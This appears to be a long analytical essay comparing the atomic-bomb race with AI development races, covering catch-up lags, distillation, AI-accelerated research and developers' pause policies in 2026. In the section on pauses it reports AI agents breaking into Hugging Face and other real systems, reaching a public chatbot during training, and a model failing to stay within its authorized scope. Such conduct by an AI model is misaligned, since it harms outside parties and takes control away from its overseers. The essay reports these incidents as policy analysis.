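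Catching up in the nuclear race may have made Stalin bolder elsewhere. He refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening. The essay suggests that without espionage the Korean War might have started later or not at all. This is speculative, since the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea had also changed the situation by 1950.

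### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The American response to losing its nuclear monopoly is the clearest example of a leader speeding up when its rival drew close. American scientists had been studying a hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than an atomic bomb, since 1942, but it had never been a priority. On January 31, 1950, five months after the Soviet atomic test, Truman announced that work on it would go ahead.

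In October 1949, a committee of his scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, had unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The majority argued that even if the Soviets built one, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Finishing second would therefore be tolerable. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge. Their proposal resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

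Truman wasn't persuaded. A State Department official who was at the final meeting recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon and, when his advisers said yes, replied that there was no choice. A Soviet group that included Andrei Sakharov had been working on it since 1948. Nobody knows whether the Soviets would have stopped if asked.

The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb with some hydrogen fuel in August 1953. By those dates, the gap had shrunk from four years for the atomic bomb to nine months. But the Soviet bomb was far less powerful, and the Soviets didn't test one that worked on the same principle as the American device until November 1955. The gap was therefore nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one treats as equivalent to the American one.

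Truman may have had other reasons for his decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Relations with the Soviet Union were already hostile after the blockade of Berlin, and members of Congress were pressing for the weapon. Still, the timing is hard to explain without the Soviet test.

### Would better knowledge of the gap have helped?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying makes races more dangerous on balance, because it narrows the lead, reveals what rivals are doing and increases enmity. The essay acknowledges that a narrower lead can also lower the risk, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, but gives more weight to the added enmity. The exposure of the Soviet spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have hurt the chances of putting nuclear weapons under international control.

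A commenter on the essay objected that a leader without information about its rival can't know that it is ahead. To be cautious, it assumes that the rival is at least as far along, and it puts as little effort into safety as it can. The American project before November 1944 fits this description quite well. Complete ignorance is safest in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the teams in the model don't assume the worst about their rivals, whereas frightened people do.

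The kind of knowledge that leaks also matters. A state can learn how far its rival has got without learning how to get there. Alsos revealed Germany's position without helping Germany, whereas Soviet spies brought home methods that let the Soviet Union catch up. The Americans overestimated Germany and underestimated the Soviet Union, and both errors gave them a reason to hurry. More accurate estimates might have made the first race less urgent and the loss of the monopoly less of a shock. However, two episodes can't establish a rule, and better information in 1949 would also have shown that the Soviets were close.

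### From bombs and disk drives to software

These cases weren't chosen at random, so they probably exaggerate how often laggards persist and leaders speed up. Lerner chose disk drives because racing would be easy to see there, and people remember the atomic bomb race because it produced a bomb. Races that both sides quietly abandoned attract less attention. The industry studies also don't measure safety, and a disk drive firm that rushed out a bad product harmed mainly itself and its customers.

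AI developers may also copy each other much faster. After stealing a bomb design in the 1940s, the Soviets still needed years of work on mines, reactors and plutonium plants. A trained AI model is a computer file, so a rival with enough suitable chips can use a stolen one immediately. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the most capable cyber-espionage organizations as having more than 1,000 staff and running operations that last for years. A government project would need the highest of RAND's proposed security levels to keep them out.

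Stealing a model doesn't provide the means to build the next one. If progress comes mostly from more computing power, as many AI researchers believe, stolen ideas are worth less. In that case, a laggard without chips is in a worse position than the Soviet Union was with its poor ore. Some knowledge is also hard to steal, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying. The founders of the new disk drive firms had learned their trade inside the companies they later competed with. Soviet agents who returned home were less useful than they might have been because their own side didn't fully trust them.

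## How quickly AI developers catch up with one another

AI developers usually match each other's models within months, and the strongest companies sometimes do it within weeks. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb.

Measuring how quickly developers catch up requires a scale that covers models released years apart. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, can't provide one because early models fail nearly all of a hard benchmark and recent ones solve nearly all of an easy one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty using results from models tested on several of them, then gives each model one score. Globaia, which charts the index, notes that the scale has no natural units. Epoch anchors it by setting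 GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others, and it can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it rises by about 4.7 points in four months (14 × 4/12).

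### Taking turns at the top

GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has held the lead for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a report on Epoch's analysis, counts 17 changes at the top from February 2024 to mid-2026. The median leading model stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

These figures make the contest look more even than it was, because they count every new model as a new leader. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models has the same 17 changes, and in eight of them OpenAI merely replaced its own model. Adding up the days by company, from the release of Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024 to that of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, gives:

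| Company | Spells in the lead | Length of each spell, in days | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 72, 200, 216, 180 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 40, 84 | 15% |
| Google | 2 | 16, 23 | 5% |

Claude Fable 5 was the fifth model to take the lead from OpenAI. OpenAI regained the lead within 12 weeks of losing it to each of the first four.

Some of those leads may not have been real. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top spot on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later. But OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so it had at least an early version of the better model before Google's lead began. The margins are also small enough that several of the 17 lead changes are closer to ties. A new record typically beats the old one by about 2 points, less than the uncertainty in most scores. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to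 165.8, and the model it replaced scored 161.7.

The lead continued to pass between companies after June. Globaia counts 12 such changes by November 2026, compared with nine in Epoch's list up to June. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index in November.

Which company is second depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Carbon at 61.2%. On a benchmark of business workflows, Carbon scored 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and Astra at 41.4%.

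Anthropic's record is the clearest case of leapfrogging. It lost the lead in September 2024 and regained it 21 months later, in June 2026. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was 4 points behind, equivalent to more than three months of progress. In the head-start model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm in that position gives up. But an AI developer, like a drug company, can still sell a product that comes second.

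### Followers that stay a few months behind

Other developers keep up without taking the lead. Many of them publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months, according to Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI.

The Chinese company Moonshot released its open model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score on November 18, so a strict comparison puts Kimi five months behind. Edwards and Emberson's main test is more lenient. They resample the benchmark results many times and count an open model as level with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against Gemini 3 Pro but failed it against GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out on December 11, its lag would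 be just over four months.

Averaged over every day of the period, the lag is four months, or six months with the strict comparison.

The gap in points supports the longer figure. It averaged 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points, so the gap may have widened slightly.

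This kind of lag measures how long ago the leaders were at a follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how soon an open model would reach that score.

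Open models took longer to catch up in the early years. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, although it didn't fully catch up. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

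Individual followers moved around much more than the averages suggest. The scores published by Epoch AI show how far each of these models was behind the leader when it came out:

| Developer | Model in 2025 | Points behind | Model in 2026 | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (US) | Grok 4, July | 0.6 | Grok 4.6, August | 6.3 |
| Meta (US) | Llama 4 Maverick, April | 11.6 | Muse Spark 1.2, August | 7.3 |
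| DeepSeek (China) | R1, January | 3.0 | V4 Pro 0813, August | 7.3 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2, July | 6.9 | Kimi K3, July | 5.2 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July | 2.7 | Qwen 3.8 Max, August | 6.1 |

In 2025 these developers were between half a point and nearly 12 points behind. By the summer of 2026 all five were between 5 and 7.5 points behind, or roughly four to six months. They ended up surprisingly close together, given that they differ in nationality, in access to chips and in whether they publish their models. One possible reason is that they all learn from the same leaders. Data on five companies at two moments can't establish this, and a new model from any of them could break the pattern.

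### Catching up in cyber attacks

Models with similar general scores can differ widely in dangerous skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

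The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from work for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026 at all four levels of difficulty. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack alone. The attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI regards the higher figure as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

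In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched only the models from before those jumps. AISI therefore warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will make similar jumps.

A follower can come within a few months of the leader on common tasks and remain much further behind on the hardest ones. In July, Kimi K3 was only about 5 points behind the leader on Epoch's general index. But The Decoder reported that British and American government institutes found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, although it beat GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2% on the benchmark, which used 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser.

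### Why catching up costs less than leading

A known capability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. Epoch AI's data include estimates of the computing power that went into training many of the models. Each later model below scored at least as high as the earlier one:

| Earlier model | Later model | Months between | Training compute of the later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | 29 | 1/38 of the earlier |
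| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 3 | 1/8 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 7 | 1/86 |

Epoch marks the figure for Grok 4 as speculative, so the last ratio could be far off. Still, the pairs show that a follower may need only a small fraction of the computing power that an earlier developer used to reach the same score. They don't measure a single rate of improvement. The first pair implies a 4.6-fold reduction in computing power per year and the second nearly 4,000-fold, which is implausible as a trend. The second pair mostly reflects the fact that, at any given time, some developers train much more efficiently than others.

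These estimates cover training the finished model but not the failed experiments, which probably cost a leader more than a follower. If a leader tries ten ideas at a cost of 10 each and one works, it spends 100, while a follower that learns which idea worked spends 10. Even without the details, a follower benefits from knowing that an approach can succeed, much as Soviet physicists benefited from knowing that the American bomb had worked.

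Published papers are the easiest way to pass on such knowledge, and leading developers have become wary of publishing it. METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that publishing it would risk giving others a roadmap. Commercial secrecy would also be enough to explain the removal. With either motive, Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could use a description of its methods without having its staff or chips.

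A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The follower benefits from the vast amount of computing power used to train the stronger model but pays only to query it. The follower's cost figures leave out the stronger model's training, which makes the follower look more efficient than it is.

Distillation may also explain the uneven results of Kimi K3, as The Decoder suggests in its headline. A copy can learn only from the answers its developer collects. If the stronger model refuses to write software exploits, or rarely needs its hardest skills to answer ordinary questions, the developer collects few examples of those skills. Competitors can't distill a model that nobody outside its developer can use.

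Researchers know things that neither papers nor models' answers contain. After Llama 4 fell far behind, Meta set up a new laboratory and recruited researchers from its rivals. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was 6 points behind the leader, about half Llama 4's gap a year earlier. Meta also spent heavily on computing power that year, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the recruits.

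Theft could shorten the gap further. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks China could probably steal the method for training a very advanced American system and could then follow within a few months. China would still need chips to use the method and to serve customers, which is why government policy targets access to chips.

If a follower learns only by copying, its lag tends to settle at a fixed number of months. Suppose it gains more when there is more to copy, so that its yearly progress is k times the gap, G, while the leader gains v points a year. The gap stops changing when

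kG = v, which gives G = v/k.

The lag in years is the gap divided by the leader's speed, which equals 1/k. With a leader gaining 14 points a year and a gap of 8 points, k is 1.75 and the lag is about seven months. If the leader's speed doubles, the gap eventually doubles to 16 points, but the lag is still about seven months.

In this simple picture, the follower never overtakes the leader, because once it catches up it has nothing left to copy. Real followers also make their own discoveries, and Anthropic must have done so to get ahead. Still, the calculation shows that a follower can stay "a few months behind" while the difference in capability grows.

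### Whether automated research will widen the gaps

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. The developer with the best system could therefore improve faster than its rivals, use the improved system to speed up its research further, and keep widening its lead. This would be a strong form of the increasing dominance found in many patent-race models, though it would come more from better research tools than from greater effort by the leader.

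Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research its Claude models do. According to Globaia, the index divides this research into 378 kinds of task and rates each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general request and a person approves the result. The share of research that Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though no part of the research was fully automated.

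Anthropic designed the index and used Claude to rate the tasks. Claude's ratings exactly matched employees' ratings 59% of the time, while two employees rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings therefore seem no less reliable than a person's. But the index measures who does the work, and a company could give a quarter of its tasks to AI without making its research much faster.

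METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to measure how fast the company's models were improving. It fitted a trend to the scores of released and unreleased models on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate of the later rate as 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess, with substantial uncertainty, is that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026.

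At the new rate, a four-month lead amounts to nearly 10 points instead of 5. If a rival stayed at the old rate, the gap would grow by 14 points a year, and the rival would need 11 months to gain that many points.

Rivals probably wouldn't stay at the old rate. They have their own strong models and can buy access to the leader's commercial ones, so the leader's private advantage is mainly its unreleased models. A follower that gets the same help four months later will speed up four months later. The gap in points would then widen, but the follower would be no further behind in time.

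Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catch-up. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Globaia, METR thinks the lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025. Epoch's scores show that it did. Claude Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind the leader in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was almost a point ahead of the previous record in June 2026. A company that moves from behind to ahead has to improve faster than the frontier does. But METR notes that 1.4 would be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

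There is also no proof that the process is self-reinforcing. METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, yet progress had only about doubled. The employees probably exaggerated somewhat, but the rest of the difference suggests that other things, such as waiting for experiments to finish, limit the pace. Still, METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months.

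A lead of a given length represents much more progress if AI development has entered a continuing feedback loop than if it has made a single jump in speed. If the pace stays at twice the old one, 2027 will see roughly two years of progress at the old pace, and a four-month lead will equal eight months. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model projects four to five years of progress, and the same lead will equal 16 to 20 months. Globaia also cites writers who point out that a single jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. They expect superintelligence around 2030 rather than 2027 if one larger training run caused the jump and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

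The next few releases from followers will be more informative. According to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about 6 points above Epoch's trend line for the frontier. A follower would need to score about 169 to be as close to it as Kimi K3 was to the leader in July. That would be a gain of nearly 12 points in four months, a period in which the frontier usually gains less than 5. Copying is keeping up with the acceleration if followers manage this, but the leaders are pulling away if it takes followers a year.

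### What the scores leave out

Epoch's figures measure the gaps between released models, but leaders often have better models they haven't released. METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that the acceleration is visible only when such models are included. If a leader holds a model back for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, a measured lag of four months is really seven. Developers could also use such delays to race secretly under an agreement to slow down.

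Followers may also look better on benchmarks than they are. Relative to closed models, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Edwards and Emberson think this is probably because open-weight developers train more aggressively for the public tests. This is another reason they expect their four-month estimate to be too low. The gap also varies by subject. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of interpreting photos of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

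Benchmarks also test one model on one task, whereas a developer's progress depends on how many copies it can run. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running at once on its main internal platform in August 2026. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the chips would score the same on the index but could do far less research. A lower price per task can partly offset this disadvantage. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. For work that doesn't need newer capabilities, the follower's model therefore gives about 45 times as many attempts for the same money.

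## How AI companies and governments have acted when ahead or behind

When rivals are a few months apart, a pause of a few weeks can change which is ahead. Some AI companies allow for this in their safety policies by making their promises depend on what rivals do. In the second half of 2026, leading developers paused some of their work, which gives some early evidence of how competitors behave when one slows down.

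### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included a promise to pause that didn't depend on what its rivals did. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

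Anthropic's promise was weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that pauses would no longer apply if the company believed it wasn't ahead of its competitors. Under version 3.4 of the policy (2026), in force since July, Anthropic will delay development if it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer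 believe we have a significant lead".

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, which is close to doubling.

Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety case, it will match its competitors' precautions and delay its own models until it has done so. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in one.

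The promise about being in the lead resembles the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions as its lead grows. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a leader has more reason to slow down when its rival is close behind. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do. It argues that if only the careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it says this hasn't happened yet. Tan's bleak result depends on a similar assumption.

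The promise to match careful rivals is closer to pacing, but if every company promised to be careful only once the others were, they could all keep their promises while racing. In June 2026 the newsletter Tech Trenches objected similarly to an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. Its *Same Song, New Ticker* repeats the newsletter's description of "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

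### OpenAI's clauses on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities, has a clause that depends on a rival's releases rather than on who is ahead. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the 2025 version, that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective.

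The clause makes sense if most of the danger comes from the most advanced system, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. That assumption is doubtful for systems that criminals could misuse, because a second company's model gives them another chance to find a weak safeguard. OpenAI's test of overall risk should catch such cases, but OpenAI carries out the test itself. The clause may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

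OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what would trigger this commitment.

The promise in OpenAI's Charter is a case of a laggard stopping so that the leader can be careful. This works best when the laggard doesn't much mind losing, and the Charter limits the promise to rivals whose values OpenAI shares. Even so, the promise may require OpenAI to stop when stopping isn't in its own interest. In the earlier numerical example with an enmity of 0.5, a laggard should stop only if its own chance of winning is below 12.5%. But a rival could have a better-than-even chance of success within two years while OpenAI was only a month behind and had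 nearly the same odds. Both companies would then be close to AGI, and each could argue that the other should stop.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both, along with rapid progress in the company's internal research, as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

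The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that for two weeks OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for deployment, a late stage of training that prepares a model for release. It also put on hold its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and much of its research on Astra and cyber attacks. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

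OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and began releasing Astra, its next flagship model, to selected customers on September 3, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The pause was short and didn't stop OpenAI from starting the release within about two weeks of announcing the pause.

Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real systems during tests, reported a partial pause on August 31. It stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

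On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Pacing has a similar meaning in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Meta was several months behind the leaders at the time. In the pacing model, a laggard races until it has caught up, so a refusal to slow down while behind doesn't show whether a company would cooperate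 later.

OpenAI paused again in late September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. An agent had reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

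OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it had accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It therefore couldn't have been responding to evidence that its rivals were also slowing down, which a company would have wanted first if it slowed only as part of a bargain.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

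*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The claim is reasonable. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 points a year, or 1.6 points in six weeks. METR estimated Anthropic's progress at 29 points a year, or 3.3 points in six weeks. A new record usually beats the old one by about 2 points, so the delay could easily deprive Anthropic of a period in the lead.

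The actual setback is probably less severe, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei said would make up for part of the delay (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The loss of their work on capabilities could outlast the delay.

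Anthropic adopted a rule that it won't use a new frontier model for capability research until 14 days after training it. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study a model before developers use it to build the next one.

Anthropic was at or near the front when it announced the delay, three weeks after releasing Claude Fable 5.2. A leader slowing down voluntarily fits both the one-shot race and the pacing model. Anthropic's own policy probably didn't require the delay, since Amodei's description of a race with gaps of a few months is hard to reconcile with clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

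The delay also differs from pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader's rival gets closer when the leader slows down. Anthropic is using much of the time to make its model harder to steal. Mathur reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Better security reduces the risk of misuse, but it also makes a lead last longer, so part of the delay helps Anthropic stay ahead.

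### What rivals did in the meantime

Rivals kept releasing models during each of the main pauses:

| Company that held back | What it held back | When | Some rival releases in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training for deployment and its largest planned run | August | Grok 4.6, Muse Spark 1.2 |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September | Google's Gemini 4 models, Claude Fable 5.2 |
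| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November | Gemini 4 Neon |

Google released the most models, with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article unsympathetic to Amodei's proposals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, but it put the general release of some newer models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

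These dates are weak evidence that rivals sped up. Companies usually finish training a model weeks or months before they release it, so Google had probably done most of the work on its October models before OpenAI's September pause. Any change Google made to its training after the pause might not show in its releases until 2027. The releases show that no major competitor stopped selling new models because of the pause.

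An earlier case shows what a leader can lose by waiting. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. In October, Tech Trenches reports, Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. By April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already made its own large jump in AISI's cyber tests, and OpenAI didn't need to speed up to achieve this.

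OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours after Amodei announced the pretraining delay, but they didn't include a matching delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed shared standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a set level of capability. InfoCom explains that OpenAI wants these standards to let companies keep developing better models without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage.

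Such standards need a measure that rivals can check. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A company could race in secret without this measure revealing it. Evaluators working inside each company, as Amodei proposes, would be much more likely to notice.

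### Whether competition ended a pause

Neither company has publicly ended a pause because of a competitor. In August, OpenAI made resuming work conditional on its new security requirements. After the September pause, it said it would resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

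Competition could still have influenced these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide when their own safeguards are good enough, and a company under competitive pressure may accept weaker ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have restarted the large run on August 28 if Anthropic had been a year behind.

Competition has most clearly affected what companies promise. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, before it had announced any of these pauses, and gave other developers' behavior as a reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update so far. Yet nine months later Anthropic delayed a model that the new policy probably didn't require it to delay. Its written commitments are therefore a poor guide to what it will do, at least when delays last only weeks.

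### Other reasons to pause

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than its position in the race does. Each pause began soon after one of its agents did something OpenAI hadn't authorized. A developer with a large lead or no lead might also have stopped work after such an incident, if only to find out what had gone wrong. OpenAI's position in August was also ambiguous, because it had lost the top score among released models to Anthropic in June but already had Astra.

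Amodei says that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted Anthropic's delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of deliberate restraint, but outsiders know about it only from Anthropic. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. A slowdown can't persuade a rival to hold back if the rival can't confirm that it happened.

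The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, before it listed its shares on November 19. In it, the company disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining "for more than a month" and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches, though otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

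The timing also fits a commercial explanation. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the share sale, and a company with that much at stake has strong reasons to prevent the theft of a model or a public accident. Liability and reputation could justify six weeks of security work even if Anthropic had no rivals. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day Amodei published the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is hard to tell whether investors saw the delay as costly.

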